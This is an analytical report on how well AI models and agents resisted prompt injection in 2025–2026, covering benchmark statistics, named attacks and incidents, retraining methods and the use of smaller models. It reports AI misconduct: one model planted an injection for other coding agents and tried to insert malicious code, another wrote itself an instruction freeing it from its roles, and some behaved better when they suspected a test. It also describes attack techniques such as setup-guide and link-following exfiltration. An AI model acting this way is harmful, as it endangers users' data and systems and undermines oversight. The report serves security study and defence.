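The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/720, or about 0.4%, for 720 independent attempts. The Trajectory Labs result is therefore compatible with a true rate of zero, but also with about 4,000 successes if a million agents each read one such attack.

The 720 attempts were not independent, because they were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If an attack fails once, it will probably fail again in the same scenario. In the extreme case where all ten runs of a scenario have the same outcome, the last nine add no information, and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

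The usual correction for cases in between is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the 720 attempts are worth about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%.

Anthropic's browser test suggests that the clustering is strong. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, about 40 of the 129 scenarios would have had at least one success in ten attempts, but only 11 did. In those 11, about 44% of attempts succeeded. The true bound for the Trajectory Labs test is therefore probably some way above 0.4%.

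Both bounds apply only to attacks of the kind Trajectory Labs used. The rule of three is valid only if the 72 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks an agent will face. They do not include attacks by someone who has studied auto mode and designed a way past it, and running the same scenarios more times would not change this.

AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports one such attack, an injection that made coding agents run an attacker's code when users asked them to check a software library for security problems. It worked on Claude Code in auto mode with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and on Codex with GPT-5.5 and automatic review. Sonnet 5 was one of the three models with a perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test. The institute did not list Opus 5 or Fable 5 among the affected models.

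Another new route was the private reasoning that AI companies return to customers in encrypted form. Researchers got one model to reason about leaking data, then passed the encrypted reasoning to another model. Willison discussed their paper in August and wrote that models seem much more likely to follow instructions that appear in their own reasoning. The companies blocked the researchers' attacks after learning of them.

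### Rehberger's attack and what to call it

On 26 August, less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, Johann Rehberger reported that he had tricked Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, into executing malicious code in 60% to 80% of runs. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* attributes these figures to three versions of the attack, which succeeded in three, three and four of five runs. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 95%. But an attacker needs only one reliable method, so the exact rate matters less here than in a test with no successes.

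Willison (2026) first presented this as a failure of auto mode's protection against prompt injection. A few days later, he accepted an objection from a reader, hyperpape, that the model had never followed a malicious instruction. Claude had chosen to run an ordinary command, and the files around it made that command harmful. Willison suggested calling this a "confused environment attack".

Users made similar points in a Hacker News thread, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, posted by Recursing. One called the attack a trojan designed for Claude's habits. Another said it had nothing to do with auto mode, since it would also work with manual approval or on a human programmer. A third, kevsim, replied that auto mode matters because it gives people a false sense of security, so they see no need to isolate the agent from the rest of their computer.

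The objection seems right, and if so, in-model separation would not have stopped the attack. Even if a network had perfectly distinguished the user's request from downloaded material, that material contained no command to ignore. System-level separation might have helped, but only with a policy against running code when untrusted files are present, and a coding agent with such a policy could do little with other people's software. Isolation would have contained the attack, whatever the attack is called. In a container with no access to passwords and a restricted network connection, the malicious code would have had little to steal and nowhere to send it.

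The case is therefore weak evidence against the forecast that training will end prompt injection, but much stronger evidence against removing the limits around an agent just because its model resists injection. Anthropic seems to agree that those limits are needed. According to Crosley, it closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability, saying that auto mode is a best-effort measure and that isolation and network controls are the real security boundary. That position is hard to reconcile with Shihipar's remark about defeating the lethal trifecta.

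### Willison's case for keeping hard limits

In 2022, Willison doubted that AI could solve AI security problems, and in 2024 he doubted that better training would stop a determined attacker. By the summer of 2026, he gave training much more credit, writing after the email challenge that the labs' work appeared to make injections much harder. He also accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step.

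Willison was less convinced that Anthropic had solved the problem. In his post on auto mode, he noted that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own experiment, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the Trajectory Labs result. He also described an attack that he did not think any version of auto mode could prevent, in which a software package's test instructions tell the reader to use a second package that secretly steals data. Programmers follow such instructions every day, and the text need not look suspicious. This is the setup-guide problem, which also defeats systems like CaMeL.

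He recommended giving agents no access to data or tools that could do serious harm if an attack succeeded. After Rehberger's report, he endorsed running unattended coding agents in a sandbox, with limited network access and without the user's passwords and keys. These deterministic limits would apply whether or not anyone called the attack prompt injection.

Such limits need careful design too. Claude's chat assistant could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned or that appeared on pages it had already opened. In July, Willison described how Ayush Paul had exploited the permission to follow links on opened pages. Paul's website led the assistant through a series of links, and the links the assistant chose revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting the assistant follow links from pages it fetched.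 The assistant lost a useful ability, but Anthropic did not have to train the model to recognise this trick or any variation on it.

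## September to December 2026: The latest tests and the record of earlier forecasts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six weeks after Anthropic published its figures for Opus 5. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as OpenAI's most robust model so far against prompt injection. OpenAI had again trained the model against GPT-Red, its automated attacker. It dropped its two older tests, which used known attacks on connectors and on search and function calls, because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Its main internal measure is now how often a model resists GPT-Red.

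Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, followed on 22 September. On 7 October they reached ChatGPT users, and OpenAI published an update on their safety, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports three scores from this round of tests. A Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives the same three and also GPT-6 Luna's score of 99.79% on direct attacks. The table lists all four scores beside OpenAI's figures for Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

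| Model | Direct attacks resisted | Indirect attacks resisted | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.95% | 96.23% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.99% | 99.79% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% | 97.13% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.79% | 95.80% | 4.20% |

The direct attacks come from the user, for example one who tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its price list, so the 99.99% doesn't measure how the model treats a stranger's email. The indirect attacks come through third-party content, as in the inbox example, and are probably harder to resist because the model must still use the content around the injection.

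Astra's failure rate on indirect attacks is about one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-6 Sol's rate is only about a quarter lower than its predecessor's, and GPT-6 Luna's 4.20% is higher than the 2.94% that TechRepublic reported for GPT-5.6 Luna in August. Yet OpenAI wrote in September that both cheaper GPT-6 models had improved substantially on their predecessors. OpenAI may have strengthened the attacks by October or tested different versions of the models, so the October figures may not be strictly comparable with Astra's.

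### What a 2.87% failure rate means over many attempts

If every attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have a 25% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, a 50% chance in 24 and a 95% chance in 100. But 2.87% is an average over many attacks, and the same average can come from very different patterns. If an attack on scenario *i* succeeds with probability p(i), the share of scenarios with at least one success after *k* attempts is

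average over all *i* of 1 − (1 − p(i))^k

The table shows what this gives for three patterns that all have an average of 2.87%.

| Pattern | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 2.87% success rate | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| One scenario in ten has a 28.7% rate, the others zero | 2.9% | 9.7% | 10% |
| Attacks always work in 2.87% of scenarios and never in the others | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

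Real results are probably closest to the middle row. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 without safeguards, for example, all the successful attacks were in 11 of 129 scenarios. An attacker who can practise on a personal account will look for such weak scenarios first.

Under the first pattern, an attacker would have a 2% chance of succeeding against Astra at least once in ten attempts and a 19% chance in 100. That is a large improvement, but still a high risk for an agent that could empty a bank account.

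### Attacks written by people

GPT-Red helped train these models, so they may score better against it than against attackers that use other methods. Gray Swan provided an outside check with 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions in early 2026, which covered coding, computer use and other tools. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

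If attempts were independent, a 0.6% chance of success on each would produce the 8.5%. Successes cluster, so the true rate per attempt must be higher, making it at least about three times Astra's failure rate against GPT-Red. The two tests differ in more than who wrote the attacks, but one would expect a gap in this direction if training against GPT-Red protects best against GPT-Red's own attacks.

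Astra's 8.5% is not comparable with the 2.0% that Opus 5 scored on Gray Swan's earlier set of 1,130 attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on that set and 27.0% on the new one, so the new set appears to be harder. OpenAI also says the version of Astra in this test had safeguards enabled, so the result may not be due to the model alone. The companies whose models Gray Swan tests also take part in its research. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who describe lessons from one of its large public competitions, include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and of the British and American government institutes for AI security.

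### Instructions from other agents

The Astra system card lists another test under alignment, although by the usual definition it tests indirect prompt injection. An agent with a browsing task finds a message board in its browser's cache. Messages there, apparently from other AI agents, encourage it to disclose private information, promise favours or approve access it should not. OpenAI revised the messages repeatedly to make them as tempting as possible.

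GPT-5.6 Sol complied with the messages in 52% of the runs in which it found the board. Astra posted or replied in 27% of such runs but never carried out the unauthorised action. GPT-6 Sol carried it out in 11%, nearly four times its failure rate against GPT-Red, and Luna never did. Astra and Luna resisted persuasion quite unlike an ordinary injected command, which is some evidence that their training generalises.

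Newer models more often suspect that they are being tested. When OpenAI replayed about 50,000 of its own employees' coding tasks, Astra's private reasoning showed this suspicion in 8.83% of them, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.75% in the original records. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its scores will overstate its resistance in ordinary use. According to 鲍, OpenAI also observed that more capable models sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. An agent that makes this mistake at work could ignore a genuine warning.

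### FrontierBreach

Most injection benchmarks use short tasks, but PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, published in November 2026, uses long ones of the kind companies give to agents, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor took the tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark of professional work, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in the real world. The attacker's goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and tampering with systems. PromptArmor uses a deterministic check, rather than another model, to decide whether an attack reached its goal.

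PromptArmor tested 22 models at medium reasoning effort. The table compares the attack success rates of an earlier and a later model from each of nine companies.

| Company | Earlier model | Rate | Later model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
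| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 38.6% | Muse Wonder | 15.2% |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | 39.0% | Inkling 2 Small | 30.0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 36.2% | Qwen3.8-Max | 30.5% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | Grok 4.7 | 33.3% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | GLM-5.3 | 37.1% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |

Google's other new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a rate of 4.3%. DeepSeek's two models were close to 50%, and Reflection's Beam 1.0 was at 72.9%. PromptArmor did not list GPT-6.2, which OpenAI described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

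Seven of the nine companies improved from one model to the next, some of them greatly. Moonshot's later model did much worse than its earlier one, so newer models are not always more resistant. OpenAI's improvement on FrontierBreach agrees well with Gray Swan's result, which came from a separately collected set of attacks. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, attack success fell by about three-quarters on FrontierBreach and by about two-thirds on Gray Swan's attacks.

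Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate in the test, 2.4%, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. All the published rates are multiples of 1/210, and PromptArmor's notes give "k=5", so each model probably faced 42 cases five times. Carbon would then have failed in five of 210 runs. Those failures could come from five different cases or from all five runs of one case. If runs of the same case always had the same outcome, the test would amount to one failure in 42, and the true rate could be as high as about 13%. Even without this correction, the margins for Carbon, Argon and Astra overlap, so their order could easily change in a repeat. The difference between Carbon and the Claude models is more likely to be real.

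PromptArmor sells assessments of the risks of companies' AI suppliers, and it gains customers when attacks work. It advertises FrontierBreach as having the highest attack success rates on leading models and as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. This interest affects the rates more than the ranking of the models, since a company that wants high rates will keep the attacks that work and discard the others. The rates depend heavily on which attacks are used. Opus 5 failed in 10.0% of runs on FrontierBreach, in 0.2% of single attempts on Gray Swan's earlier set and, with Anthropic's safeguards, in none of the attempts in the browser test.

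PromptArmor's boast also counts in Google's favour, because it implies that other benchmarks had found no successful attack on Carbon. PromptArmor tried hard to break the model, using attacks taken from real incidents, and succeeded in about one in 40 runs.

### Retraining on near-duplicate attacks

OpenAI's recent gains came largely from finding attacks automatically and training models to resist them. But in *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a search that found more attacks led to a less safe retrained model.

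The researchers attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with two similar published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. PISmith broke 68.75% of the practice tasks and RL-Hammer 33.39%. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, there were 560 practice tasks, and PISmith collected 7,132 working attacks while RL-Hammer collected 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. The strongest attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

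The explanation the researchers favour is mode collapse, in which the attacking model finds one trick that works and keeps repeating it. The tools' training method makes this likely. For each task, the attacker proposes a group of injections, and each gets a reward *r* of 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. The method then calculates

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes injections with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If two injections in a group of eight work, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure −0.58. A trick that the attacker has used a thousand times earns exactly as much as a new one.

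Both tools are designed to encourage varied attacks, but they measure variety by wording. PISmith rewards less predictable wording, and RL-Hammer can reward injections for differing from each other in their text. An attacker can score well on these measures without changing its approach. According to Zorz, RL-Hammer's developers reported that it did this by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training on thousands of these attacks may teach the target to resist only one trick, such as a false claim that the user's task is already finished.

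A simple calculation shows why a larger collection need not help. If a strategy makes up a share *q* of the attacker's output, the chance that it never appears among *n* attacks is

(1 − q)^n

A strategy with a share of one in 10,000 has a 49% chance of being absent from a collection the size of PISmith's. If mode collapse reduces the share to one in 100,000, the chance rises to 93%. When a strategy is absent, the defender learns nothing about it, though an outside attacker may well think of it.

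The experiment used only 40 tasks. The two percentages correspond to 19 and 11 of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also chose those 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried.

To correct the problem, they built a system, also called PIPETTE, that breaks successful attacks down into a small set of recurring components, each meant to represent a strategy. The attacker gets an extra reward when a successful attack contains something the known components can't account for, so rewording an old attack no longer earns that extra reward.

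PIPETTE also changes the defender's reinforcement learning by assigning credit to individual tokens, discouraging those that follow the injection and encouraging those that the user's task needs. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score to a whole run, which does not show where the model went wrong, so the model may learn to abandon any task in which the data looks suspicious. With no attack present, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of AgentDojo tasks, up from 61.86% before retraining. Standard attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks on the three models tested this way.

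OpenAI's method does not necessarily have the same fault. He and colleagues collected attacks against a fixed target, whereas GPT-Red's targets learn alongside it, so it stops earning rewards for a trick once they learn to resist it. But a search can still miss whole strategies, and a good score against the attacker used in training would not reveal this. OpenAI guarded against the problem in its jailbreak tests by taking half of a fixed set of prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. For prompt injection, the closest equivalent is Gray Swan's collection of attacks by people.

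Retraining can therefore keep improving a model as long as the search keeps finding new strategies. A calculation that halves the attack success rate each round assumes that the search will keep finding them. When a company announces that it has trained its agent on thousands of successful attacks, Zorz suggests asking how many of those attacks used the same strategy.

### What researchers expected in 2025

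At ICLR, a machine learning conference, in spring 2025, Jagielski asked 22 researchers, most of them specialists in the security and privacy of machine learning, for the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected that year. Several gave more than one answer:

- Twelve expected an injection to make a coding agent write malicious code.
- Eleven expected the theft of private data.
- Five expected widespread influence on people's opinions or purchases, for example through web pages that make an AI search tool recommend a certain coffee maker.
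- Three expected an agent with control of money to lose it.
- One mentioned self-driving cars, possibly not until 2026.

Five people, some of whom are also in the other groups, thought prompt injection would not be very harmful in 2025. Javier Rando, then at ETH Zurich, expected criminals to have other attacks that were more profitable and took less effort. Yiming Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that people would give agents enough access for an injection to do much harm, and guessed that the damage would be under $10 million by the end of the year.

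Only one participant mentioned defences. Jagielski took the others' silence as an implicit forecast that nobody would solve prompt injection in 2025. He drew this inference cautiously, because the worst outcome will happen on a badly defended system even if someone has built a secure one. The year's incidents likewise show how the weakest widely used products perform, not what the best models can resist. A prediction-market question that uses Linux and Chrome as its standard would not settle whether models can resist prompt injection either, because it asks about jailbreaks of open-weight models.

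The poll's respondents did well at naming the targets. In mid-2025, researchers identified EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Cross, one crafted email could extract confidential data without any action by the user, which is almost exactly what the eleven had in mind. The sceptics' argument about easier crimes also has some support. In the largest loss Cross mentions, thieves took $40 million from the cryptocurrency company Step Finance in January 2026 by compromising executives' devices, with no AI agent involved.

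### The incidents of 2026

Coding agents, the poll's most popular answer, became a more serious concern in 2026, when an attacker compromised a release of the widely used coding agent Cline. In May, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents, that could allow an injection to run unauthorised code. Cross points out that the fault lay in how the framework connected the model's output to its tools. A robust model would have made these flaws harder to exploit, but the model's test scores would not have revealed them.

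In July, Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a document could spread through Copilot for Word. When someone used the document as source material for a new one, Copilot could alter the new document and copy the instructions into it, and the new document could then infect others the same way. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before publication. Willison (2026) noted that there was still no fix for the whole class of attack. According to a report by Adversa AI that Cross cites, OpenAI's red team found in simulations that GPT agents, too, could spread an injection through email replies, files and Slack posts.

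Self-copying changes the arithmetic of small success rates. If each infected document becomes source material for *m* others, and the injection takes hold in each with probability *p*, one document infects m × p others on average. The attack spreads when

m × p > 1

and dies out when the product is below 1. At a success rate of 30%, a document would have to reach only four others to keep the attack going. At Astra's 0.21%, it would have to reach nearly 500. A model does not have to be perfect to stop an attack of this kind, though a widely used company template might still reach that many documents.

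In another incident that month, the attacker was an AI model. The UK AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills with internet access and without the developers' usual cyber safeguards. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 mistook a real software project for part of the exercise and tried to get malicious code into it, partly by planting a prompt injection for other coding agents. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm. But if agents can write injections on their own initiative, the number of attackers is no longer limited by the number of people interested in attacking.

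OpenAI also reported that a model in training had written something like an injection to itself. Agents summarise their work when they run short of space, and this one added an instruction to its summary saying that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots. It then continued its task as before. OpenAI saw this extremely rarely, and not in the training run that produced Astra. Labelling text by its source would not help much here, because the model wrote the summary itself.

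At the Infosecurity Europe conference, Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, still called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). He argued, as Schneier and Raghavan had in 2025, that models cannot reliably enforce privileges within a sequence of tokens. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, that remains true of GPT-6 Astra, yet its failure rate fell to 0.21%. Fogel also gave a practical warning that is harder to answer. He said that in some attacks a list of approved commands had helped the attacker, because the agent already had permission to run every command the attack required.

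Willison made the boldest forecast for 2026, predicting "a challenger disaster for coding agents security". The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after managers had grown used to a fault that earlier flights had survived. In August, Willison stood by the prediction but wrote that he would very much like to be proved wrong by the end of the year. None of the incidents described here comes close to that scale.

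If the year ends without one, the forecast will have failed, but the worry behind it will lose only part of its force. Suppose that someone gives equal weight to two views, one on which such a disaster has a 50% chance of happening in any year and another on which the chance is 10%. After a quiet year, the probability of the more alarming view is

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 36%

A second quiet year would lower it to about 24%, provided that agents had not been given much more access in the meantime.

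## 2025 to 2026: Cost per token and the use of smaller models

A business that processes millions of emails or web pages may not want to pay a frontier model to read them all. This leads to an argument for keeping separate channels however well the best models resist injection:

1. Frontier models cost more per token than smaller ones.
2. Businesses therefore give high-volume reading, such as sorting, extracting and summarising, to smaller models.
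3. Smaller models may be easier to inject.
4. An attacker only needs to fool the weakest model that can influence an action.
5. Separating instructions from data therefore remains useful even if frontier models resist nearly every attack.

The argument combines claims that different people have made for different purposes. NVIDIA researchers argued that small models are cheaper and good enough for most of an agent's work. Gray Swan's competition showed that attacks on strong models usually work on weak ones too. OpenAI conceded that relying on a very intelligent model to resist manipulation will not always be cost-effective.

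### How much cheaper small models are

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a 2025 NVIDIA paper, defines small models as those that run on a common consumer device fast enough for one user. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The paper estimates that serving a model with 7 billion parameters reduces latency, energy use and computation by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

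NVIDIA's *How Small Language Models Are Key to Scalable Agentic AI* gives the same ratio but applies it to frontier models in general. This claim is less precise, because providers set the price customers pay, and model size is only one influence on it. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token. NVIDIA has a commercial interest too, since the page promotes one of its own small models.

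The paper argues that small models suit agents because agents break a job into steps, most of them narrow and repetitive. A company can log the requests its agent makes to a large model, group the similar ones, and fine-tune a small model for each group on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. A large model may still direct the work. In the inbox example, a small model would read the twelve emails and a frontier model would decide what to do about them.

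The paper concedes that running many small models may not save money. A central service can keep its chips busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a company's own specialised model may sit idle for much of the day. The paper says "the jury is still out" on this objection. Despite the possible savings, new agents in 2025 still used large general models, which the paper attributes to past investment in central infrastructure, unsuitable benchmarks and a lack of publicity for small models.

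But smaller models do read a lot of untrusted text. OpenAI put its two cheaper GPT-6 models into ChatGPT in October 2026. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) describes open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters as the usual choice for universities and small companies with limited budgets. These organizations generally can't afford to retrain a model for security.

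### Are smaller models easier to inject?

The fairest way to study the effect of size is to compare models from one developer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. An attack usually counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer hid this from the user. The table compares these results with those of three tests that used fixed attacks.

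| Test | Smaller or cheaper model | Larger or more expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5: 1.3% | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% |
| *INFUSE* | GPT-5-Nano: 8.4% | GPT-5: 26.3% |
| *INFUSE* | Gemma 3 12B: 18.7% | Gemma 3 27B: 13.8% |
| *INFUSE* | Qwen2.5 14B: 20.9% | Qwen2.5 32B: 25.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B: 47.0% | Qwen2.5 14B: 42.5% |
| Jaiswal and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B: 71.3% | Qwen3 4B: 0% |
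| Jaiswal and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B: 62.8% | Gemma 3 4B: 0% |

The smaller model did worse in five of the seven rows. In the competition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came between the other two Claude models, at 1.0%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more robust than the larger Nova 1 Premier, but it is also newer and scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge. Across all 13 models, scores on that test were only weakly correlated with robustness, and the correlation could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that the developer and its training methods affect robustness more than capability does.

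GPT-5 did much worse than GPT-5-Nano on *INFUSE*, which hides commands in the material that agents meet during long command-line tasks. GPT-5 often treated an injected command as a required step, carried it out, and then finished the user's work, which it completed in 94.3% of attacked runs. The low attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.2%, reflects a spending limit that cut runs short.

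The two zeros from Jaiswal and colleagues should also be read with caution. They gave each model 94 prompts collected from forums, code repositories and research papers. Many of the prompts asked for forbidden content, so the test was closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection. Some other models with perfect scores had often returned nothing. In a separate jailbreaking test, Qwen3 4B failed to complete any of its 73 runs.

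Two studies of more specific uses found different effects of model size. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on injections from real web pages. Small models followed them 4.2% of the time, large open models 1.2%, and medium and closed models 0.6%. Small models flagged 4.8% of the attacks, and closed models flagged 25.1%. But *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), which covers models that rank search results, found that larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were mostly easier to manipulate than smaller ones. The main exception was the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on which one attack worked 99.9% of the time.

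Cheaper models are therefore often less robust, but not always. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was more than twice as easy to inject as the larger Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark, but slightly harder for GPT-Red to inject. Buyers have to test the specific models they are considering, preferably in the software that will run them. *INFUSE* ran its main tests in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple agent, and when it replayed successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, only 22.4% worked again.

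### Fisher's test of 42 models

In August 2026, Dave Fisher, who runs the one-person company Revenant Systems, ran just over 5,000 injection attempts against 42 models in three days. In the main test, a tool result contained a command to print a meaningless code word.

| Model | Parameters | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | 30 of 32 (94%) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 75 of 90 (83%) |
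| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Largest of the three | 31 of 90 (34%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 80 of 90 (89%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 80 of 90 (89%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 0 of 90 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 80 of 90 (89%) |

Within NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family, the largest model did best by a wide margin. Yet the only model to resist every attempt had 4 billion parameters, and one with 675 billion failed almost every time. The pattern also differed by developer. OpenAI's cheaper models were its weakest, Anthropic's cheapest model was its strongest, and Google's models ranged from perfect to completely compromised. Fisher suspects that some labs put more work into protecting their flagship models, which would explain the Nemotron results even if size had no direct effect.

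The samples were small. Fisher ran each attack six times per model, so 90 attempts cover only 15 conditions. If the attempts were independent, Gemma's perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. If all six runs of a condition always had the same outcome, the limit would be about 18%. *RIPA* (2026), a study of injections against robots controlled by language models, shows how misleading a few runs can be. After five runs, every success rate appeared to be 0% or 100%, but after 100 runs one of them was 61%.

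The task was also artificial, since printing a code word harms nobody, and some models may have recognised it as a test. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, identified the injection in 62 of 86 attempts but followed it in 39 of those 62. Its reasoning included a guess that the test rewarded printing the word. A high failure rate may therefore partly reflect a model's guess about what the tester wanted. Fisher also found four mistakes in the scoring and design, and corrected them by rescoring the saved responses.

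A more realistic test gave 16 of the larger models a refund tool and a customer ticket containing an injection. The models issued an unjustified $500 refund in 34 of 144 attempts, and 12 of the 16 did so at least once. Mistral Large 3 issued the refund in two of nine attempts, and gpt-oss-120b did so in five of nine. Nine attempts per model are too few to rank them, but Mistral's result suggests that whether a model obeys a harmless command is a poor predictor of how it will handle money.

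The larger models all obeyed commands more often when they could also carry out the user's task. With equally calm wording, they obeyed 88.5% of these commands, but only 34.4% of those that required abandoning the task. GPT-5 behaved similarly on *INFUSE*. An attacker who wants to steal data has no reason to interrupt the user's task, so benchmarks that count an attack only when the model abandons the task will miss many dangerous attacks.

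### The weakest model that can influence an action

Suppose that an attacker can reach several models, and that each has tools that could do the harm the attacker wants. If an attack succeeds on model *i* with probability p(i), and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one model fails is

1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(n))

If prompt injection succeeds against one model 0.1% of the time and against another 2% of the time, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 2.1%. Making the first model immune would lower that only to 2%.

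Attackers can also reuse attacks that beat a strong model against weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and found that they worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found a similar pattern with web agents. Successful attacks on GPT-5, the most robust model in that test, carried over to other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those on DeepSeek-R1. A business that adds a weak model to a system therefore gives less skilled attackers a way in, and gains little protection against someone who can already beat the strong one. Dziemian and colleagues recommended isolating untrusted text from the decisions that control an agent, in addition to training.

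However, a weak model is only dangerous if its output can lead to a harmful action. If a small model can only label emails "urgent", "ordinary" or "spam", an injection can at worst produce the wrong label. If it writes a summary for a frontier model that holds the tools, the injection has to survive in the summary and then work on the frontier model. If the first step succeeds 2% of the time and the second 0.1%, the attack works on average once in 50,000 attempts.

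That figure is too optimistic if the frontier model trusts the summary more than it would trust the email. This happened in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, where an agent treated everything in another agent's message as its user's request. A hijacked reader can also change an account number in its summary, which leaves no command for the frontier model to resist. The harm a weak reader can do depends on how the software passes along its output, which system-level separation is meant to control.

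### Models tuned for a single task

A small model may be safer if it has never learned to follow instructions. Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023), in *Jatmo*, used this idea to build a defence. An ordinary application sends a model its instruction P together with the data D. Jatmo moves the instruction into the training:

1. The developer collects harmless examples of the data, or has GPT-4 invent some.
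2. An ordinary model, the teacher, receives the instruction with each example and writes an answer, R = M(P + D).
3. The developer fine-tunes a base model, which has had no training in following instructions, to produce R from D alone.

The resulting model F performs one task. In use, it receives only the data, so the application calls F(D) instead of M(P + D). A Jatmo model trained to summarise product reviews has learned only that task, so it should treat a command in a review as more text to summarise.

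Piet and colleagues tried this on seven tasks, including translation and spotting abusive comments, with at most 400 training examples for each. Answer quality stayed within 2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The best attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only two of 23,400 injected inputs succeeded against a Jatmo model. The defence adds no cost when the model runs and may save money, because a narrow task often needs only a small model. But the developer has to train a new model for every instruction, which rules out general assistants.

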